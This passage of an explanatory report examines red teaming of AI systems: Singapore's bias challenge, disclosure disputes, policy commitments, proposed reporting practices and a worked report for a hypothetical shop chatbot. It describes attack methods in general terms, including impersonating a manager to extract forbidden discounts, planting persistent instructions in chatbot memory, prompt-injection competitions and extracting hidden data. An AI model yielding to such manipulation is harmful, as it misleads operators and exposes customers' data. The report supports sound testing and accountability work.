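| | Replies flagged | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |
| Online | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

The last column shows that annotators rejected about two in five of the replies that participants flagged as biased. It is not an attack success rate, because it leaves out every reply that participants didn't flag.

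At the in-person event, 86.1% of the accepted replies came after a single message, and 69.4% were in regional languages. IMDA concludes that bias is easy to elicit in everyday use and that safeguards may be weaker outside English.

The scoring rules encouraged short attacks by awarding three points for a success that took one message, two points for two messages and one point for three, so the 86.1% partly reflects that incentive. The regional-language figure partly reflects which languages the participants spoke best, as IMDA acknowledges. Participants also sent different messages to each model, so the results aren't a fair basis for ranking the models.

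Some of the replies accepted as biased may not have been. Participants succeeded with questions such as which Chinese city is the richest, which can have a factual answer. Other questions forced a model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit crimes, and IMDA suspects the models may have simply picked whichever group came first. Annotators had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would have preferred a sliding scale.

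IMDA is now exploring automation because it found the human work so demanding. It plans to turn the participants' attacks into benchmarks, which is one reason it rewarded single-message attacks. The benchmarks would preserve local knowledge, but they would test only for biases that people had already found. IMDA has also continued to use human testers, and its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second round in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether AI apps leak data.

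### When the public doesn't learn the results

IMDA published its methods, its findings and many of the biased replies. Another of the three exercises ended very differently. In October 2024, red-teamers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues say four companies submitted their products and a US government partner, which they don't name, helped organise the event.

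The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies the partner as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It reports that participants found 139 new ways to break the systems, but that the results were never published, reportedly for political reasons. Independence from the developers therefore doesn't guarantee publication, because a government can have its own reasons to withhold results.

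NIST (2025) describes a related pilot in which people tested apps that plan meals, plan trips or discuss television shows without spoilers. Even on these everyday subjects, annotators couldn't tell in 111 of 741 initial judgements whether an app had broken its rules.

### Is the public invited too late?

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. The researchers value these events as public education, but they object to the imbalance of power, because participants can only point out faults in systems that companies have already built, without having had any say in the design.

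The Singapore exercise only partly answers this objection. Its participants helped decide which biases to test, but the models were already in use. Customers who test the shop's chatbot could report that it handles refunds badly. If the shop had consulted them earlier, they might have said they didn't want a chatbot to handle refunds at all.

Early consultation can't replace testing, because people can't foresee every fault in a product that doesn't exist yet. Singh and colleagues want the public involved in both. That would be a bigger commitment for developers than a weekend event, since changing a design may mean delaying a product or giving up a feature.

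### Publish now, later or never?

Attack methods and results help defenders find weaknesses, but they help attackers too. The usual compromise in computer security is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Longpre and colleagues say that without clear rules for AI, some researchers share their findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce and slower to reach the public.

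Dreadnode took the opposite approach in 2026, when it published its automated test of Meta's Llama Scout. The paper reproduced some of the model's harmful answers in full, including malicious code and steps for making chemicals. Dheekonda, one of its authors, told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publication. He also had not checked whether later versions of the model resisted the same attacks.

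Dheekonda argues that the attack techniques were already public, so defenders gain more from testing their systems than attackers gain from reading about it. But he acknowledges that tools like Dreadnode's make attacks easier for people with less programming skill. Even if the techniques were well known, the paper could have described them without printing the dangerous answers. Readers can use such answers to check an automated judge's verdicts, but researchers could meet that need by showing the answers only to vetted reviewers.

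Giving Meta advance notice would have helped less than giving it to the maker of an online chatbot. A company can fix a chatbot on its own servers for everyone at once, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Meta could still have used the time to warn users and improve the next version.

Unlike Dreadnode, which gave the developer no warning, Feffer and colleagues asked companies first if they could test their closed models. The companies ignored their requests, so the researchers learned nothing about the models.

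A deadline would help with the second problem. Under coordinated disclosure, a company that ignores a report can usually delay publication for only about 90 days, whereas one that ignores a request for permission can delay a test indefinitely. A safe harbour would remove the need to ask permission, at least for tests that follow the published rules.

Developers also have to decide whether to share their own testing tools. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating its tests.

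### Legal duties and voluntary promises

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of this testing a legal duty. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Longpre and colleagues quote a provision that requires developers of models that pose "systemic risks" to give the authorities a detailed description of any "internal and/or external adversarial testing". This wording appears to cover both automated and manual attacks, but it doesn't require either in particular. It also lets developers rely on their own staff, and the description goes to regulators instead of the public.

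The United States relies on voluntary cooperation. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to share their strongest models with officials up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days. Officials can use this time to look for dangerous abilities, but the order doesn't let them stop a release. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Geo News (*Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*, 2026) that the government needs the power to block models that threaten national security.

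Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also signed an accord with the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes it as a one-page set of voluntary standards, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord provides for internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board.

In December 2026, the companies agreed to dates for some of these steps. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

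As of early December, the first deadline is weeks away. The reported terms don't include red teaming or specify whether the auditors will publish their findings or can require fixes. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring an auditor who reads internal test reports and never attacks a model.

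## Which shared practices have been proposed, and are they followed?

There seems to be no finished standard for what a report on automated red teaming must contain, so an auditor who only reads a company's test reports depends on what the company chose to include. Several communities have proposed practices, and they largely agree that a team should define what counts as a failure before testing, examine the whole product, say what it didn't test and plan for repairs in advance. The few audits available suggest that published work follows this advice only in part.

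### What each community asks for

| Community | Problem it wants to solve | What it asks a team to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | Automation that ignores the people who work with it | Build workers' skills, leave them the decisions that need judgement, protect their health |
| Measurement research | Success rates that nobody can compare | State the harm criterion and number of attempts, check the judge against people |
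| Computer security | Tests that stop at the model | Start from likely attackers and damage, test the whole product, track each fault until someone fixes it |
| Public policy | Red teaming that passes for proof of safety | Let outsiders in, publish the limits of the test, use other checks too |
| Standards bodies | Different words and procedures for the same work | Use common terms and document each step |

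Earlier proposals from human-computer interaction include Zhang and colleagues' three aims for automation. Measurement researchers have mostly written rules for interpreting success rates. The other communities have produced manuals, policy advice and draft standards.

The broadest checklist is the question bank in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers published in 2024 after finding no agreement on what red teaming involves. A team answers the questions in three phases.

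Before the test, the company records which version of the model it will attack, what safeguards are in place, which weakness it is looking for and why it chose to test that one first. It also sets a threshold of acceptable risk. Without a threshold set in advance, a company can see a 4% failure rate and then decide that 4% is acceptable.

For the test itself, the team describes its members and their likely blind spots, its instructions, and its time, computing power and access to the model. It also considers whether a real attacker would have similar resources. Afterwards, it reports what the test cost, whether the test met its goals, who may read the findings, who is in charge of each fix, and how someone will check that it worked.

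The question bank is outdated in treating automation as an auxiliary tool for human red-teamers. It has no questions about how often an automated judge is wrong or about the health of the people who read the results. The researchers called it a starting point and invited others to refine it.

### Security: look beyond the model

Microsoft's red team describes each test by the system, the person it is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact and working backwards, because a team that starts with a favourite attack may find faults that hurt nobody. They also recommend matching the attacks to the model's abilities, since there is little point in sending encoded instructions to a small model that can't decode them.

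One of Microsoft's cases shows why testing should cover the whole product. A video-processing application contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file and possibly reach the company's internal systems. The fault was outside the AI model, so an attacker model would not have found it by chatting with that model. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network.

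The team relies heavily on PyRIT, its own free software for automated attacks, but doesn't want automation to remove people from the process. In its experience, AI judges do well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains explicit sexual content. Judging replies about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons requires specialists.

Majumdar and colleagues would start red teaming much earlier and end it much later. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and give questions for each. In the first stage, the online shop's red team would ask whether the shop needs a chatbot at all. In the last, it would ask what happens to stored customer conversations after the chatbot is retired.

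Some researchers also want a shared system for reporting faults, since one weakness can affect many products. A coordination centre would collect reports on a standard template and forward them according to their tags. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with a particular Llama model. The researchers acknowledge that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI, because AI models behave less predictably than ordinary software.

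The newest security guidance is the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The manual has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Most come directly from ordinary security testing. Persistence, for example, usually means keeping access after breaking in. For the shop, it might mean planting an instruction that stays in the chatbot's memory and affects the next customer.

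### Policy: a test isn't a certificate

Policy researchers worry more about what companies and governments will claim based on a test. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue that red teaming works best when everyone can agree that an attack succeeded. They drew on interviews and on observations of the 2023 event at DEF CON.

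In one DEF CON challenge, participants tried to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. They made more than 2,000 submissions, and over 1,000 succeeded. Scoring these submissions doesn't require a panel of experts. Fairness is much harder to test this way, because people who disagree about what is fair will disagree about whether the red team found a problem.

Friedler and colleagues recommend that organisations combine red teaming with tools such as external audits and public consultation, give outsiders access, state what the test can't assess, and, before it begins, have staff and money ready for repairs.

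CSET reached similar conclusions from a workshop in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. Participants agreed that the field had no established best practices. CSET stresses that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that a system has none.

CSET also suggests some practices that suit automation. A team could run the same attacks on a version of the model without its safeguards to measure how much the safeguards contribute. If 30% of attacks succeed without them and 28% with them, the safeguards add very little protection, even when 28% is better than another company's figure. CSET also proposes measuring how many characters or words differ between the prompts that defeat successive versions of a model.

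CSET considers making companies liable for harm their models cause, to give them a reason to improve their testing. But it cautions that the harm is hard to quantify and that liability wouldn't necessarily make companies disclose their tests.

### Where the formal standards stand

Official standards are arriving, but so far they provide more vocabulary and general security advice than instructions for red teaming.

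In the United States, NIST released a draft list of attacks, defences and terms in November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides.

In January, NIST also asked the public for advice in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). As of May, it planned to release a draft AI cybersecurity framework in the summer, with separate guidance for generative, predictive and agentic systems, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

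The international bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) covers testing in general. Part 7 will cover red teaming, including how to plan a test, carry it out and report the findings. ISO/IEC registered that project in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN still listed it as a project in August 2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

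ISO/IEC is also drafting part 8, which covers assessing systems that generate text from text prompts and includes red teaming as one of the methods. Singapore proposed this part, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*.

IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* describes ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard published in January 2026 that sets out 13 security principles for AI systems, from design to retirement. The standard covers how to secure a system, which is a much wider subject than how to attack one.

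MLCommons provides the shared list of hazards that SalamahBench uses, but a team needs more than a list of hazards to decide how to attack a system or to check whether its judge works.

### A model report for the shop's chatbot

Developers already have some narrower templates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites audit cards, which describe the context of an evaluation, and STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The report below combines the recommendations from all five communities for an automated exercise. The shop's figures are invented.

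| Entry | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3 of the chatbot, with a copy of the checkout. Tested: 20 forbidden discounts. Not tested: leaked addresses, refunds, languages other than English. Limit set beforehand: success in no more than 1% of attempts |
| Instructions | Full text attached. The attacker may send chat messages but may not edit the discount policy or any product review |
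| Attacker | Name and version of the attacker model. It sees the chatbot's replies but not its hidden instructions |
| Attempts | 50 for each discount, continuing after a success, so 1,000 in total. Computing cost: $20 |
| Harm criterion | The chatbot promises a discount outside the policy. "I'll see what I can do" doesn't count |
| Judge and validation | An AI model, with its instructions attached. It flagged 60 replies. People confirmed 45 of those, and found no missed promises in a random 150 of the other 940 |
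| Human reviewers | Two customer-service employees, who labelled all 210 replies separately before seeing the judge's verdicts. Time: 10.5 hours each |
| Worker protection | No more than two hours of reading a day, full pay for breaks, and no penalty for skipping a reply |
| Findings | 45 confirmed successes, covering seven of the 20 discounts. Most came from an attacker posing as a manager |
| Fixes | The web team made the checkout reject any code the shop didn't issue. The chatbot's new instructions tell it to ignore claims of staff status. The strongest attack worked 12 times out of 20 before the change and 0 out of 20 afterwards |

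A shop that published only an "attack success rate" could choose from three figures in this test, each accurate for what it measures: the judge's unchecked rate of 6% per attempt, the confirmed rate of 4.5% per attempt, and the rate of 35% per discount.

Readers can also use the validation entry to estimate how far off the 4.5% might be. It records no mistakes in 150 replies, which rules out a miss rate above about 2% with 95% confidence. The judge could therefore have missed up to 19 promises among the 940 replies it passed. That would bring the true rate to 6.4%, and both 4.5% and 6.4% are above the shop's 1% limit.

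The repair has not been shown to work as well as it appears to. Twenty failures in a row rule out a success rate above about 14% for that one attack. To show that the chatbot now meets the 1% limit, the shop would need about 300 attempts without a success, using a mixture of attacks like the original one. The checkout change also doesn't stop the chatbot from promising a discount, and a customer with a written promise may expect the shop to honour it.

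A small developer could complete this report in a few days. A large developer might need a separate report for each area of risk, with a much longer worker-protection entry for violent or sexual material.

### Does published work follow the advice?

Academic papers often leave out basic information. In Wan and colleagues' review, nearly a third of the papers never defined harmfulness, and in Sinha and colleagues' review, none of the AI papers reported the planning stage.

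The evidence on companies is older and more limited. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* compared six exercises from before 2024, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and one of those included a full set of 38,961 attacks. None of the six reported its complete financial cost, and it was often difficult to tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems adequately. Although all six found risky behaviour, none led to a decision to withhold the model.

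A newer audit, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), grades the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. One company scored 10% on having outsiders repeat its safeguard tests. It had promised red teaming by its own staff with help from external experts, but gave no detail about the process, methods or expertise required. It scored 21% on the transparency of its results, partly because it had committed only to publishing "performance on public benchmarks". The audit grades what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than that.

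No one seems to have published a similar audit of the system cards that developers released in 2026. Checking one card can't replace such an audit, but it shows where the model report would add information. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 is a good one to check because the company also published a paper and an announcement about GPT-Red, the automated attacker it used. The table counts an entry as disclosed if any of these documents contains it. A dash means that no gap stands out.

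| Entry | What OpenAI discloses | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A private copy of a public prompt-injection competition, without the products' extra safeguards | – |
| Instructions | The kinds of goal, and where the attacker may plant text | – |
| Attacker | How OpenAI built and trained GPT-Red | Outsiders can't use GPT-Red to repeat the test |
| Attempts | A success rate per attempt | – |
| Harm criterion | The actions that count as harm | The announcement doesn't say whether an attack also had to stay hidden from the user |
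| Judge and validation | Programs and AI judges, with some scoring errors acknowledged | No error rate for the screening that rejected invalid attacks |
| Findings | Results for successive models, including weaker results on attacks kept out of training | – |
| Fixes | Training on GPT-Red's attacks, then tests on harder ones | – |

The table omits human reviewers and worker protection, which a company may describe in its general policies rather than in an individual model card.

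OpenAI discloses a lot about the attack but much less about the accuracy of the scoring. This gap matters most when the success rate is low. GPT-Red succeeded in 3.77% of its attempts against the flagship version of GPT-5.6. If the scoring had wrongly counted 2% of failed attacks as successes, about half of the reported successes would be false. The real error rate could be much lower, especially where a program can check the outcome, but readers can't tell without a measured rate.

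The later card for GPT-6 Astra also reports success over 15 attempts, which suggests that developers can add useful entries without waiting for a standard.

### Objections to common standards

Some people doubt that a standard can keep up with new attacks. An attack that is new when a committee starts writing may no longer work by the time the standard is published, and the ISO/IEC project on red teaming was still unfinished 16 months after its registration. Victoria Pillitteri, who works on NIST's cybersecurity guidance, told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that "everything does have to move faster".

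The objection is strong against a standard list of attacks but weaker against a standard report format. Any automated test has a target, a number of attempts and a way of judging success, whatever attacks it uses. A committee could require reports to include those three items and leave the attacks to a separate list that somebody updates every month.

Another concern is that companies will aim only to satisfy a checklist. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warns that the practice could become "an approval-stamping process", and Friedler and colleagues say it should never serve as a seal of approval. A template can make this worse if teams only have to state whether they validated their judge, because they will always say yes. Requiring them to report how many verdicts people checked, and how many of those were wrong, makes it harder to comply without validating the judge.

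Even when it reports numbers, the shop could mislead readers by choosing 20 discounts it already knows the chatbot will refuse, then completing every entry honestly. An audit that consisted only of reading reports would miss this, so an outside auditor would have to question the scope and run some attacks independently.

Companies also argue that detailed reports help attackers and reveal trade secrets. CSET accepts both as understandable reasons for keeping some details private. But most entries in the model report don't contain an attack. For example, an attacker can't use the fact that two people spent 10.5 hours checking replies to break into a chatbot. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* also describes the cost of a test as fairly safe to publish. Developers can share working attacks only with vetted reviewers.

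The list of untested risks is the hardest entry to justify publishing, because attackers can use it to decide where to look. But customers need the same list to decide whether a product suits them. The shop could publish broad categories, such as "refunds", and give the details only to its auditor.

Secrecy can also delay fixes, because public attention sometimes prompts them. Researchers once found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI and published 90 days later. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after publication, and even that response was a rare exception.

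### What should be the same everywhere?

The communities disagree most about how much of a test to standardise. CSET would like people to be able to compare how well different systems were red-teamed, which requires common measures. Majumdar and colleagues want standard templates for reporting faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want clearer communication, but they warn that individual frameworks are "often overly restrictive" and invite other teams to use only the parts of their own framework that fit. Zhang and colleagues want people to keep designing some tests for particular places and communities.

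People also disagree about what red teaming is for. Friedler and colleagues think it works best on well-defined flaws. Microsoft's team values it partly for finding kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet. DEF CON's organisers fixed 21 challenges in advance. This made the results easier to score but ruled out unexpected discoveries, and some participants felt it wasn't really red teaming.

These aims conflict if one test has to serve all of them. A team can't compare its success rate with last year's if it adds a new kind of harm halfway through, but without such additions it will keep looking for last year's problems. Splitting the exercise in two solves much of this. The shop could run the same 20 discount attacks on every version of its chatbot, then give testers a day to look for anything else, and report the results separately.

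The same division would help if the shop opened its Mexican branch. Both branches could fill in the same ten entries and share some of the attacks. People in Mexico would choose the other attacks, write their own harm criterion and check the judge's verdicts on Spanish replies. Head office could compare the branches on the shared attacks, but would have to read the local findings one by one.

Standardising the report but leaving part of the test open doesn't settle who controls that part. Friedler and colleagues want outsiders to have access and take part. Most of Microsoft's advice is for a company's own red team, which reports its findings to the product teams that make the repairs. A standard could require a company to name the people who chose which risks to test, but a company that picked only its own engineers would still comply.
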